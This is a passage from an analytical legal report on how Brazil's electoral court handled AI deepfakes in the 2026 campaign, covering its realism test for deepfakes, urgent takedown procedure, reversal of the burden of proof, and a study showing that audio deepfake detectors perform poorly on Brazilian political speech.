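On 27 August the court scheduled the convention case for the following Tuesday (O Dia, *TSE pauta julgamento sobre deepfake de Bolsonaro para próxima terça*, 2026). It decided three points that evening, and Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) gives the votes.

The court rejected the federation's request by 4 votes to 3. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira voted with the rapporteur, Nunes Marques, while Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. Under the thesis the court adopted with the decision, content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a real recording and its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or expression.

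By 5 votes to 2, with Cueva and Azevedo Marques dissenting, the court limited the deepfake ban to electoral propaganda.

The court held, by 4 votes to 3, that a show of support at a party convention does not automatically become early electoral propaganda because the convention is streamed online. Judges must look at the content, language, intended audience and context.

Meio News describes the rejected request as one for urgent relief, while TVT News reports that the court refused to impose a fine. The difference matters somewhat in practice because a refusal of urgent relief leaves the final judgment open.

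The majority declined to punish the video because they did not regard it as propaganda. The realism test made the headlines but does not seem to have decided the outcome, since the video was made to reproduce Jair Bolsonaro's face and voice and was realistic on any ordinary understanding of the test. Abrão (2026), in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*, quotes Nunes Marques as saying that support addressed to a party's members "is not necessarily to be confused with propaganda directed at the electorate". He treated the convention as a closed event even though the party had streamed it on YouTube, noted that the video did not explicitly ask for votes, and saw no intention to get round the law.

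The dissenters thought the AI manipulation should count whether or not anyone had asked for votes, although Aranha, one of them, accepted that the ban covers only propaganda. She still voted against the video, so she presumably thought it was propaganda.

The majority is right that a convention serves a real internal purpose, since a party uses it to choose its candidates. If streaming alone turned speeches of support into propaganda, most modern conventions would be illegal early campaigning. But the argument works better for a live speech than for this video. A presidential convention is also a television event, and a party that streams a message from its most famous member surely hopes that voters outside the party will see it. The factors in the thesis would allow a judge to reach that conclusion in another case, so its outcome is hard to predict.

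The ruling also accepted part of an argument that the court had rejected in May. Leitão's lawyers had wanted to read the deepfake ban together with the opening clause of Article 9-C. Limiting the ban to propaganda has that effect, because the word "propaganda" appears in the opening clause but not in the deepfake paragraph. Cueva's own vote in May had paraphrased the paragraph as a ban "in electoral propaganda", but the phrase did not affect the outcome then because Leitão's TikTok post was clearly propaganda.

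### A cartoon, an endorsement and a cloned voice

Suppose a campaign posts an AI-generated cartoon of a rival as a squeaking puppet. On the objective reading, this is synthetic video that creates the image of a living person in order to harm a candidacy, so the ban applies even if the campaign labels it. On the September reading, the campaign needs only a label, because nobody could take the puppet for a real recording. It still may not use the cartoon to spread notoriously untrue facts or publish a new one in the last 72 hours before the vote. If the editing was as crude as Leitão's lawyers said, his celebrities probably belong in the same category as the puppet, and the September test would have saved him R$15,000.

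A realistic synthetic video of an absent politician endorsing a candidate is a deepfake under both readings, even if the politician consented. Since September, whether it is lawful has depended on where the campaign shows it. It remains unlawful in an advertisement, but it may be lawful at a convention if it addresses party members and doesn't explicitly ask for votes. If the campaign later used the same clip in an advertisement, that use would presumably be unlawful.

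The realism test makes the least difference for cloned voices. Under the objective reading, a candidate may not use a labelled clone of her own voice to read out her manifesto. The September reading probably forbids this too, because a good clone is designed to sound like a recording and a manifesto is propaganda. The TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) announced that in August the court had also agreed with ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, to create a list of "forbidden voices" of candidates and electoral authorities. The list is a sensible precaution against impostors, but it shows how little room the court's approach leaves for candidates to use clones of their own voices honestly.

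A puppet that speaks in a perfect copy of the rival's voice is harder to classify, because only the voice passes the realism test. The thesis lists image, voice or expression as alternatives, so a judge could find a deepfake in the soundtrack alone. Another judge could reasonably reply that no listener would mistake a puppet show for a recording of anyone.

### The pending cases

On the day of the judgment, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 cases, including videos that simulated political support and others that presented invented opinion polls. After the ruling, judges in such cases had to decide first whether the material was propaganda and then whether it could pass for a recording.

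For many of the simulated endorsements, the answers would be the same as before, since a realistic fake posted to win votes meets both conditions. Defendants with crude or comic material gained most, because they had almost no defence under the objective reading. If a video shows only a false chart of an invented poll, it does not imitate a person, so the deepfake ban does not apply on either reading. A judge would have to rely on the opening clause of Article 9-C, which bans untrue facts and does require potential harm to the election. The deepfake ban does apply if a cloned newsreader presents the poll.

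### What campaigns could have known

In April 2026, a campaign lawyer in Maranhão could have told a client that a crude satirical deepfake was probably lawful. By mid-May, the lawyer would have had to say that it was unlawful, and in September that it was probably lawful again, even though the resolution had not changed.

The court had been warned that this might happen. Coura and colleagues, writing for a working group of electoral lawyers, complained that the resolution gave no workable test for separating what Article 9-B permits from what Article 9-C forbids. They predicted that each side would pick its provisions "self-service", according to its interests. In January their group approved an alternative based on identity, which it sent to the court for the February hearings. It would have banned reusing existing material to simulate a real person's image or voice, with or without permission,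 and required labels on new creations that imitate nobody in particular. That test has its own defects, since it could also catch a recognisable caricature. But the court could have adopted it, or a realism test, before the March deadline, when it did not yet know whose video it would have to judge.

Nunes Marques drafted the March revision, which left the definition of a deepfake unchanged. By September he had led the majority that narrowed it in a case about Flávio Bolsonaro, whose father had named Nunes Marques to the Supreme Court when he was president. Mendonça, another Bolsonaro nominee, joined him. This does not establish bias, since Toffoli, whom Lula named to the Supreme Court, voted the same way, and Mendonça had already relied on realism in the football case. Still, within three weeks the court ordered the removal of an unlabelled video that mocked Flávio Bolsonaro and refused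 to act against one that promoted him. The cases differ in audience, labelling rules and tone, which may well justify the different results. But the results would be easier to accept if the court had written these distinctions down in March, before it knew whom they would affect.

The change also affected parties unequally. Brazilian parties must hold their conventions between 20 July and 5 August. A party that followed the May judgment and kept realistic avatars out of its convention learned on 1 September, almost four weeks after the convention period ended, that it could perhaps have used one.

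It is less clear whether the Constitution forbids a change of this kind. The one-year rule in Article 16 refers to a "law", and a judgment is not a law. But in 2012 the Supreme Court extended the idea behind the article to courts. The case (RE 637.485) concerned a mayor who had served two terms in one town and then won office in another. The court held that when the electoral court changes its case law during an election or just afterwards, the new reading applies only from the next election.

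Arguably, the September ruling falls squarely under that precedent, because the full court had unanimously and explicitly called the ban objective less than four months earlier. The best answer is that there was no settled case law to change. The May judgment concerned the 2024 election, the regional courts had ruled differently, and Nunes Marques presented the September ruling as the point at which the court began to define "the contours" of the ban. This answer is plausible, but it means that the court fined a candidate in May under a rule whose contours it had not yet defined.

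Applying the 2012 precedent here also raises a practical problem. In that case a mayor lost his office under the new reading, and the Supreme Court was protecting his reliance on the old one. In September the new reading removed a prohibition. Postponing it until 2028 would have required judges to keep punishing cartoons during the 2026 campaign under a reading that most of them no longer held. Article 16 therefore probably does not invalidate the ruling, at least on the realism test. The limit to propaganda is more doubtful, because the change disadvantaged rivals who had obeyed the wider ban.

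### How much satire gained

Defenders of the ruling can argue that a late correction is better than none, especially when it narrows a restriction on speech. The argument is strong for satire, where the realism test removes most of the problem with the objective reading. Taken literally, that reading made an animated caricature of a politician grounds for loss of office, although a newspaper cartoonist could draw the same scene by hand without that risk. No statute requires that result, and it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's protection of satire.

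It gives less protection to satire that looks real. Many jokes depend on a straight face, and Mendonça held in the football case that a playful tone does not by itself remove the risk of deception. The order in that case still let Farias repost the video with a label. The September definition does not clearly allow that. A labelled video of a football match with a lifelike Lula and a lifelike Flávio Bolsonaro can still simulate a real recording, and if it is electoral propaganda, the deepfake ban applies despite the label. On the morning of the judgment, Correio do Povo's *TSE julga hoje regras para deepfakes e IA em campanhas eleitorais* predicted that the court would keep the ban even for labelled material.

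Mendonça's formula would have handled this better, since a clear and permanent label makes a "false perception of authenticity" less likely. The court instead adopted wording about the resemblance to a recording. For a satirist with a realistic video, a label seemed to be enough under the unanimous August decision but might not be under the divided September one.

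## The urgent takedown order, from complaint to removal

The definition of a deepfake matters most to campaigns when a judge uses it to order a post removed. A single judge can do so within hours of a complaint, before the post's author has answered. The procedure is based on Article 96 of the Elections Law, and the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.608* sets out its steps and deadlines. *Resolução nº 23.756* amended that resolution in March 2026 but did not change the articles on what a complaint must contain, how the defendant answers and how the full court hears an appeal.

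### Filing a complaint

Parties, party federations, coalitions, candidates and the electoral prosecution service may file a complaint. Voters cannot file one themselves, but they can report a fake to the platform or hope that a campaign takes it up. In a presidential race the complaint goes straight to the electoral court, where three substitute members serve as auxiliary judges and share such cases equally. Full members, including Mendonça and the court's president, Nunes Marques, also issued orders in 2026.

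A lawyer or a prosecutor must sign the complaint. It must give the post's exact web address and prove that the person named as the author posted it. Any lawful evidence that the post was online is enough, so a screenshot need not be notarized. The TSE recorded that the complaint about the August football video also listed the video's 2,487 likes, 283 shares and 448 comments, and its author's roughly 727,000 followers. The rules do not require such figures, but listing them helps a lawyer argue that waiting would do harm.

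A lawyer can file a complaint against whoever is responsible for an anonymous account, as long as it includes a request that the judge have that person identified. In September 2022 Lula's coalition filed a complaint against those responsible for six Twitter profiles. The people behind the profiles had used a photograph of a lookalike to claim that a businessman who refused food to a woman because she would vote for Lula was himself a Lula supporter. According to the news site Congresso em Foco, Cármen Lúcia gave Twitter 24 hours to remove the posts and hand over data.

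### From the injunction to the defence

The judge can rule on an injunction as soon as the complaint arrives. The court may notify the parties of the ruling at any time from 8 a.m. to midnight, and outside those hours if the judge says so. By 20 July of the election year, each platform must register an email address and a mobile number that uses a messaging app. If a platform fails to do this, an order takes effect when the front desk of the company's headquarters receives it. The platform need not be a party to the case.

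A removal order must contain the exact address of the post, or it is void. It must also give the platform a reasonable time to comply, at least 24 hours. Article 38 of Resolution 23.610 lets judges shorten that period in exceptional circumstances, if they justify doing so. These rules were in force in 2026, when the best-known order of the run-off campaign set a deadline of three hours.

The judge rules before hearing from the post's author. Notice of the case starts both the time the judge has set for removing the post and the two days the author has to file a defence. If the removal deadline is 24 hours or less, the post should be gone before the defence is due.

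The court notifies candidates and parties by instant message, but it notifies anyone else at a physical address, which the complainant has to supply. A platform can therefore receive an order on a phone at 11 p.m. while the notice to a private user is still on its way to their home. The user may well learn of the case only when the post disappears, since the procedural resolution does not require the platform to tell the user. The two days for a defence start only when the notice is valid, so late notice does not shorten them, but it leaves fewer days before the vote.

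An author cannot appeal separately against the injunction and has to ask the same judge to reconsider it, in the defence or in closing arguments. Damares Alves, a former minister running for the Senate, was in this position in 2022, when an injunction removed her video about leaflets that she said Lula's government had distributed. Congresso em Foco reported that her lawyers then contested the order. The Ministry of Health had in fact distributed a leaflet at a São Paulo LGBT parade in 2007, so the dispute was at least partly about how she had presented it. An author's reply is most useful in disputes like this one, and much less useful when a video is obviously fabricated.

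The full court can vote on whether to confirm an injunction, as it did with the football video, but the resolution gives the author no appeal that would force a vote.

### The order of 21 October 2026

On 21 October, four days before the presidential run-off, Nunes Marques ordered 20 posts attacking Lula suspended. Lula's campaign had complained about 32 profiles, which together had 1.4 million followers and 23,800 posts, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The order was much narrower than the complaint. It covered posts by Flávio Bolsonaro and three federal deputies, Gustavo Gayer, Mario Frias and Gilvan da Federal, and barred all four from posting the same messages again.

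The campaign argued that members of Congress who supported Flávio Bolsonaro were spreading deepfakes in an organised way, and that anonymous posts created a false impression that voters everywhere rejected Lula. The judge found that the profiles contained false messages made with AI, according to a caption in Estado de Minas, a newspaper that carried the Agência Brasil report.

That finding is a sound basis for removal under Article 9-C if it holds for each of the 20 posts. The argument about anonymous posts would have been a poor basis because it could not apply to four politicians posting under their own names. A court also cannot check an impression of unpopularity against the facts as it can check a fabricated speech.

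Instagram, X and TikTok had three hours to comply. Late that evening, aRede's *Posts contra Lula seguem no ar após prazo de 3 horas* (2026) reported that 18 of the 20 posts were still online after the deadline. The ban on reposting did not depend on the platforms, and from the next day the 72-hour blackout also prohibited new synthetic content about candidates. But the blackout does not cover posts already online, so removing those still depended on the platforms.

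The table applies the resolution's ordinary timetable to this order. It assumes that the defendants received notice the same evening and that everyone used all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 2 days | 23 October |
| Prosecutors' opinion | 1 day | 24 October |
| Judge's decision | 1 day | 25 October, the day of the run-off |
| Appeal to the full court | 1 day | 26 October |
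| Other side's reply | 1 day | 27 October |
| Full-court judgment | 2 days, or the next session | 29 October |
| Appeal to the Supreme Court | 3 days | 1 November |

These deadlines are short for any court and run through weekends, and judges can finish before they expire. Even so, the first decision after both sides have been heard could come as late as election day, and the first by anyone other than the original judge as late as four days after that. An author who loses a post in the last week of a campaign should probably treat the injunction as the final decision.

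The judges who review an order can also include the one who issued it. When an auxiliary judge's decision goes to the full court, that judge presents the appeal to the others and votes on it. The electoral court's president decides whether an appeal may go on to the Supreme Court, so in this case Nunes Marques would have screened an appeal against an order he had signed himself.

### How an order spreads to copies

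Users can repost a video faster than lawyers can list its web addresses. In right-of-reply cases, in which a candidate demands space to answer an attack, the judge can extend a removal order to copies only if the complainant asks, gives each copy's address and proves that the content is identical. Moraes defended a faster route in 2022. According to Peduzzi, he argued that someone who wins an order against a falsehood and then finds more copies will simply ask the court to extend the order to identical content. Brasil de Fato explained that under that year's emergency resolution, the court's president could extend an order without a new request from the parties or prosecutors.

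The March 2026 rules moved much of this work to the platforms, which must remove "substantially equivalent" posts once they know of an order. Under the TSE's Article 9-E, the judge may also alert other platforms, on request or unprompted, so that they act preventively. So a complaint about one Instagram post can lead to the removal of copies on TikTok and X without anyone filing anything about those copies.

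The court has a stricter system for false claims about voting machines, the electoral process or the electoral courts. Under Article 9-F, quoted in training slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, judges must follow the full electoral court's rulings on identical content. In July, TSE (2026) described a public repository of the court's rulings on electoral disinformation. Since March, judges have had to check this repository before acting against such claims on their own motion.

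The repository protects speakers as well as removing posts, because Article 9-F also binds judges to rulings that left content online. A local judge in Mato Grosso, for example, cannot take down a claim about voting machines that the full court has allowed. This makes treatment more equal, but the gain is limited because the repository contains only full-court rulings and Article 9-F does not cover attacks on candidates. An injunction like the one of 21 October appears to fall outside the system for both reasons.

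A copy is harder to define. The training slides distinguish identity from similarity, a broader concept, and the March rule covers posts that reproduce the removed content "in whole or in part". Read literally, that includes a journalist's post that shows ten seconds of a fake to debunk it. A judge would surely see the difference, but no judge looks at the copy. The platform compares it with the original and is liable if it leaves up too much.

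People who post copies are worse off than the original author. They are not defendants, so the court does not notify them or give them two days to answer. Article 28 requires platforms to explain some removals to users, but not removals of deepfakes of candidates.

### What judges may do without a complaint

Electoral judges have "police power" (*poder de polícia*), an administrative power to stop unlawful advertising without waiting for a complaint. Under the electoral court's Súmula 18, they cannot use it to open a case and fine someone. According to a second set of TRE-MT slides, this power covers the medium and form of an online advertisement, but not its content. For example, a judge can act against an advertisement because it appears on a company's website or omits a running mate's name.

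The exception is falsehoods about the voting system, which a judge can stop by administrative order without a complaint. A judge who finds a fake announcement that voting has moved to Monday can have it removed at once, but has to wait for a rival or a prosecutor to file a complaint before acting on a deepfake of a candidate. The person affected by an administrative order can challenge it through a writ of mandamus, a separate suit against an official's act.

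This division of labour is sensible because candidates have lawyers and every reason to complain, while a lie about the voting date may injure nobody in particular. It raises more concern when the alleged falsehood is about the electoral courts themselves, because the judge then acts without a complainant and on behalf of the institution that the post criticises. In these cases the judge needs to take more care than usual to distinguish a false claim from a harsh opinion.

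### Removal by agreement

Platforms remove some posts without a court order. According to the TSE, it signed partnerships with digital platforms in July 2026 to fight disinformation, and Nunes Marques called for a clear division of responsibilities between the court and the companies. The March rules require platforms to build a tool for candidates and parties to report violations. A campaign can therefore request removal by filling in a form, and the company decides whether to grant it.

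Borges makes the case for this route in *A possibilidade de remoção de conteúdos desinformativos pelas plataformas digitais*, arguing that content on social media moves faster than even the electoral courts' fast instruments, so court orders alone cannot be enough. The events of 21 October give the argument some support, since most of the posts were still up when even a three-hour deadline passed. They also weaken it a little, because the platforms that missed a judge's deadline are the ones Borges would rely on to act without a judge.

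An agreement is milder than an order because the company can refuse it. But a company that refuses risks liability under Article 9-E, so its consent is less free than the word "partnership" suggests.

The informal route also shifts the burden of going to court onto the post's author. Under Article 96, the complainant needs a lawyer, an address and evidence, and a judge has to agree. When a platform removes a post after a report, the author has to hire the lawyer, file the case and show that the post was lawful. No judge has ordered the removal, so there is no ruling for the repository. Much of the criticism of secret censorship in Brazil fits this route better than ordinary complaints, in which the notice to the defendant must include a copy of the complaint and access to the full digital file.

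### Prior restraint and whole channels

Article 220 of the Constitution forbids political censorship. The court's defenders reply that its judges act only after publication. An order against an existing post is not a prior restraint if the term means requiring approval before publication. But the term can also mean any ban imposed before a court has finally found the speech unlawful, which makes every injunction a prior restraint. This wider definition is more useful here because a campaign that loses its video for the last four days suffers much the same loss whatever the order is called.

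The scope of the order matters more. An order against one post leaves the author free to make the same criticism in other words. The reposting ban of 21 October went a little further but covered messages the judge had already seen. In 2022, in a case about Lula, the full court went further again and banned new posts "of the kind", which left speakers to guess which posts were similar enough to be banned.

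On 13 October 2026, Nunes Marques issued a much broader order against Exército do Lula ("Lula's Army"), a pro-Lula WhatsApp channel with 3.7 million users. Pontes (2026), in *Nunes Marques suspende novos posts e seguidores no Exército do Lula*, reported that the order barred the channel from posting updates or accepting new followers until 48 hours after the campaign registered the channel's address with the electoral courts. The March rules impose that waiting period on existing addresses that a campaign did not declare when it registered its candidate, so the order did not depend on whether any message was true.

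A neutral registration rule carries less risk of political bias than a judgment about truth. The order lasted only 48 hours, but it silenced the channel completely for two of the twelve days left before the run-off. A judge could instead have ordered the campaign to register by the evening and fined it for the delay.

The rules on accounts have a similar gap. Article 38-A limits only the removal of profiles. For other breaches, Article 9-D lets a judge suspend a profile, as long as the order sets the length of the suspension. A real person cannot permanently lose an account under Article 38-A, but a suspension that ends the day after the vote would do most of the same damage. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, welcomed the new due-process duties on platforms but listed account removal among its concerns.

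### How good the reasons are

The resolution requires judges to state precisely which content in an advertisement must be removed. The guide *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024) also says that the electoral courts should interfere as little as possible with online content, to protect free expression and prevent censorship. Some of the reasons judges gave in 2026 were weak by this standard.

In early October Nunes Marques and Mendonça ordered Lula, his wife Janja and their allies to take down a post criticising Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Vilanova (2026), in *Nunes Marques e Medonça mandam Lula, Janja e aliados retirarem post*, the court objected to claims "without concrete basis" about what a government led by Flávio Bolsonaro's party would do. Much of what voters hear in a campaign is prediction of this kind, and no judge can establish in October whether a future government will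 cut a benefit. A court can properly stop a party from inventing a line in a rival's manifesto, but "without concrete basis" is vague enough to cover ordinary pessimism about what a rival would do.

Mendonça's order of 25 August has a narrower version of the problem. According to Agência Brasil, he suspended an AI video of Flávio Bolsonaro because it did not show real recordings of the candidate. But that is true of every synthetic video, including the labelled ones that Article 9-B allows. The realism test that Mendonça proposed in the same decision better explains the result.

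These orders at least show judges acting against both campaigns. Nunes Marques ruled against Lula's side in early October and again on 13 October, then in its favour on 21 October. Maia (2026) reports in *Nunes Marques dá 24 horas para Meta, Google e X prestarem informações* that on 22 October he gave the three companies 24 hours to supply information about Exército do Lula, which Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign accused of coordinating supporters' posts. Four decisions are too few to establish that he was even-handed, but they make it hard to argue that he simply served one candidate.

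### Reversals, and the case for acting first

Judges reverse each other, sometimes quickly. In 2022 Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, a member of the electoral court, refused to order the removal of a video linking Lula to corruption cases. The full court overturned his decision and gave Twitter 24 hours to take the video down, according to the news site Itabira Online. Ricardo Lewandowski, who led the majority, objected that nobody had ever charged Lula in those cases. Moraes thought the video manipulated true premises to produce what he called "second-generation disinformation".

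The channel case is a more recent and stranger reversal. Cueva, who was also the court's inspector-general, had issued a provisional injunction that let Exército do Lula operate. Nunes Marques suspended that injunction with a provisional order of his own. Bezerra (2026), in *Nunes Marques suspende canal ‘Exército do Lula’ até regularização no TSE*, describes this as an internal dispute at the court. The campaign then registered the channel.

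Both reversals led to more restriction. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that review does not automatically protect the speaker. They also show how much the outcome for an author depends on which judge decides last before the vote. Sanseverino and the majority saw the same video but disagreed about whether true statements, arranged misleadingly, could justify removing it.

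Defenders of urgent orders argue that a remedy after election day comes too late. They are right about candidates targeted by fakes. The electoral court did not decide two deepfake cases from the October 2024 municipal elections until May 2025 and May 2026, according to the TSE (2026) judgment in the Fortaleza case. If judges had to wait for a final ruling before ordering removal, every successful fake would stay online for the whole campaign.

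Their other answer, that a court can restore a post it took down by mistake, is much weaker. As first written in 2019, the propaganda resolution let posts that broke only electoral rules go back up after the election. This keeps the posts on record, but restoring a genuine video after the vote helps its author as little as removing a fake that late helps its victim.

Urgency therefore justifies deciding before the author has answered, but it does not explain why the author then has no prompt appeal to other judges. The full court's votes on the football video and the Aparecida posts show that it can review such orders before an election. It could review any injunction issued in the last two weeks before the election within a day or two, after reading the author's reply. Some authors would still lose their posts wrongly, but more than one judge would have considered their reply before election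 day.

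## Proving that content is fake within days

A second judge helps less when the parties dispute whether a recording is real, because that judge has no better evidence than the first. The summary procedure allows no time for an expert to examine a file, so the judge decides based on the complaint and whatever the defendant can submit.

A preliminary viewing is often enough to show that content is fake. In the TSE's August ruling on the football video, Mendonça relied on one, referred to the "apparent" use of AI and mentioned no forensic test. He hardly needed a test, because Lula had not played a football match against Flávio Bolsonaro and anyone could check whether the clip had a clear label. Mendonça also limited the harm from a possible mistake by refusing to order automatic blocking of copies by hash (a digital fingerprint of a file), removal across all of Meta's platforms, or a warning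 to other companies.

A cloned voice is much harder to judge. If a candidate seems to admit to a bribe in a private room, the judge cannot tell from the scene that it is fake, and the lack of a label matters only if the clip is synthetic. In The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*, the electoral lawyer Alberto Rollo warned that AI manipulation is difficult to identify with certainty, even with forensic analysis. Neisser added that the Federal Police also struggle to identify it.

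### Making the publisher prove it

Normally, whoever accuses a publisher of posting a fake has to prove it. Article 9-I, which the TSE added in March 2026, lets a judge reverse that burden in complaints about synthetic content. The judge must give reasons and must find that the manipulation is so technically difficult to prove that it would be excessively onerous for the complainant to prove the breach. The publisher then has to prove that the content is lawful by showing how and at which stages of production AI was used, and that the information is true.

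The rule makes good sense against a campaign that produced the video itself, because the campaign has the raw footage and editing files while its rival has only the finished clip. If the rival had to prove the video was fake, the campaign with the most convincing fakes would be the safest from complaints.

The rule's conditions concern how hard manipulation is to prove. The text does not require any particular degree of suspicion, although The Rio Times describes the rule as applying when someone suspects manipulation. Manipulation is hardest to prove when nobody manipulated the clip, so, read literally, the conditions are easiest to meet for genuine recordings. At the injunction stage, the complainant must still show that the complaint is probably right. The danger is greater in the final decision, when a publisher who cannot prove authenticity may lose.

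As of early December 2026, no reported decision appears to have applied Article 9-I. The football ruling did not cite it, and the dispute over the convention video was about whether the law allowed the video, not whether the video was synthetic. The rule therefore has to be judged mostly on its wording.

The constitutional presumption of innocence protects defendants in criminal cases, so it does not strictly forbid reversing the burden of proof in a complaint that ends in content removal or a fine. But Article 9-I also covers breaches of Article 9-C, under which a candidate can lose office, and it does not distinguish mild consequences from severe ones. A publisher's failure to prove that a clip is genuine may justify taking it down for a week, but it is a poor reason to remove an elected mayor and should carry no weight in a criminal trial.

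### A poster without the original

Suppose a nurse in Recife receives a WhatsApp voice message in which a candidate insults health workers, and she posts it on Instagram. The candidate complains that the voice is cloned. The nurse does not know who recorded the message, has never had the original file and has two days to answer. If the judge shifts the burden of proof to her, she will probably lose even if the recording is genuine.

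Boselli and colleagues call this the risk of "impossible proof". They accept that the court meant well, but they expect campaigns to use the rule against authentic material to burden their rivals. They point out that simple video and audio editing leaves no technical record that an expert could audit, and that many popular AI tools keep no verifiable record of what they generate. A person who reposts or remixes a clip may be unable to find out how it was made.

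A journalist who has the original may be unable to hand it over without exposing a source, whose confidentiality the Constitution protects.

Article 373 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets judges shift the burden of proof in ordinary civil cases, but not if the new burden would be impossible or excessively difficult to meet. Article 9-I omits that limit. Because the electoral court uses the Code to fill gaps in its own rules, the nurse could argue that the limit still applies. A judge who agreed could ask a campaign for its editing files but ask the nurse only where she got the message, which would answer most of the objection.

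### Detectors and Brazilian political speech

Detection software might save time. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Brazilian political speech. The test dataset, ParlaSpoof-BR, was built from recordings in the Chamber of Deputies' sound archive, collected from January 2024 to July 2026. It contains 2,000 genuine clips of 40 speakers, half men and half women, from all five regions of Brazil.

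They made 36,000 fakes from these. They made 10,000 with five text-to-speech systems, which read out a text in a cloned voice, and 10,000 with five voice-conversion systems, which make a recording of one person sound like another. They made the remaining 16,000 by replacing only part of a genuine clip.

The researchers then ran three detectors: AASIST, a smaller version called AASIST-L, and DF-Arena-1B, a far larger model trained on fakes in many languages. The table gives their results. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

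| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 90.7% | 90.0% | 49.6% |
| AASIST-L | 95.5% | 94.5% | 53.9% |
| DF-Arena-1B | 74.6% | 42.0% | 33.8% |

The two AASIST detectors and DF-Arena-1B each have an equal error rate of about 1% on a standard benchmark. On Brazilian parliamentary speech, the AASIST detectors caught most fakes only because they flagged nearly every clip as fake. DF-Arena-1B was clearly better, but it still flagged more than two in five genuine clips.

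Its success also depended heavily on how the fake was made. It caught every clip from some generators but only 48% of those from Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech system. Small edits were the hardest to catch. The researchers had a language model choose a minimal change that altered a speaker's meaning, such as "approved" to "rejected". DF-Arena-1B, which normally analyzes only the first four seconds, caught 9.5% of these clips, and 16% when the researchers ran it over the whole recording. It flagged untouched recordings more than four times as often as these doctored ones, which suggests that it was responding to something other than the manipulation.

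The detector also flagged genuine recordings as fake after ordinary processing. It flagged 98.9% of them after they were cleaned up with Resemble Enhance, a program for noisy speech. It flagged 94.8% of genuine clips converted to the OGG audio format, but 18.7% of those converted to MP3. WhatsApp also sends voice messages in an OGG format, though perhaps with a different kind of compression, so the nurse's genuine clip might look fake because of how it reached her.

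Gris and colleagues found that the equal error rate varied by only 2.9 percentage points between genders and 2.3 across regions. This is mildly reassuring about equal treatment, although the study had only 40 speakers from five regions, or about eight per region. Detection accuracy seems to depend much less on a candidate's accent than on which program the forger used or how many times people have forwarded and converted the file.

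The study did not test human examiners, who can do more when they have the original file and enough time. But it strongly supports the warning from Boselli and colleagues against treating a detector's result as sufficient evidence.

### What a flag is worth

A judge who mistook a detector's error rate for the share of flagged clips that are genuine would trust even a much better detector too much. In a hypothetical case, campaigns dispute 1,000 clips, of which 200 are synthetic. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. It flags 180 fakes and 80 genuine clips, so about 31% of the flagged clips (80 of 260) are genuine. A judge who removed everything it flagged would take down 80 genuine clips and leave 20 fakes online.

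The share of mistakes is so high because genuine clips outnumber fakes by four to one. If half of the disputed clips were fake, only 10% of the flagged ones would be genuine. A judge therefore needs some idea of how common fakes are among disputed clips, and nobody has a reliable figure.

At the rates measured for DF-Arena-1B, the same 1,000 clips would produce about 149 correct flags and 336 false ones. A flag would therefore raise the chance that a clip was fake from 20% to about 31%, which is some evidence but far too little to justify removal.

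### When a politician calls a recording fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage often called the "liar's dividend". Natalia Lima, a director of the firm Oficina Consultoria, told Correio Braziliense in September that part of the risk was creating doubt about what is true. False denials make detectors less useful, because each one adds a genuine clip to those in dispute.

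The closest Brazilian case from the 2026 campaign is still contested. In early October the magazine Veja published audio in which the former banker Daniel Vorcaro made accusations against Lula. According to Veja's *Os detalhes da perícia que comprova a autenticidade do áudio de Vorcaro* (2026), Vorcaro spoke of paying R$30 million towards a film about the president and an undisclosed sum to the Lula Institute. On 9 October, sixteen days before the run-off, Lula's campaign lawyers went to the Federal Police, who considered investigating whether the audio was authentic (Bahia Notícias' *PF deve investigar se áudio de Vorcaro sobre Lula é falso*).

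That afternoon, Brasil de Fato's *Defesa de Vorcaro desconhece áudio; PF e PGR desmentem relato da Veja* (2026) reported that Vorcaro's lawyer, Daniel Bialski, was not familiar with the recording and that the police and federal prosecutors had denied Veja's account. Less than half an hour later, Bonin's *Defesa de Daniel Vorcaro confirma que áudio sobre Lula é do banqueiro* (2026), in Veja, quoted Bialski as saying that the voice was Vorcaro's. Both statements can be true, since a lawyer can recognise a client's voice on a recording he has never heard before.

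By the next day Alexandre Padilha, an ally of Lula, had sued for a right of reply to the story (O Dia's *PF desmente Veja e Padilha aciona Justiça sobre fake news contra Lula* (2026)). Correio do Brasil's *Notícia falsa publicada na ‘Veja’ é desmascarada* (2026) reported that Veja had admitted editing the audio, but Correio do Brasil is a minor outlet and its headline called the story an electoral crime. Veja, defending its own story, announced on 17 October that a forensic examination had proved the recording authentic.

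This case shows how slow authentication can be. Veja announced its result eight days after Lula's campaign went to the police, while a complaint about propaganda should reach its first full decision within four days. The case does not establish that the campaign dismissed a true recording, or that AI played any part.

The case also raises three questions: whether the voice is Vorcaro's, whether someone edited the recording misleadingly, and whether what he says is true. An audio examiner can help with the first two but not the third. Yet Article 9-I would require a publisher to prove that the information is true as well as explain any use of AI. If a rival campaign reposted the audio and a judge reversed the burden of proof, the campaign might have to prove the payments themselves. Mendonça's football ruling set a more realistic standard, requiring factual accusations against a candidate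 to have a minimum basis in verifiable facts.

### Where the court can find expertise

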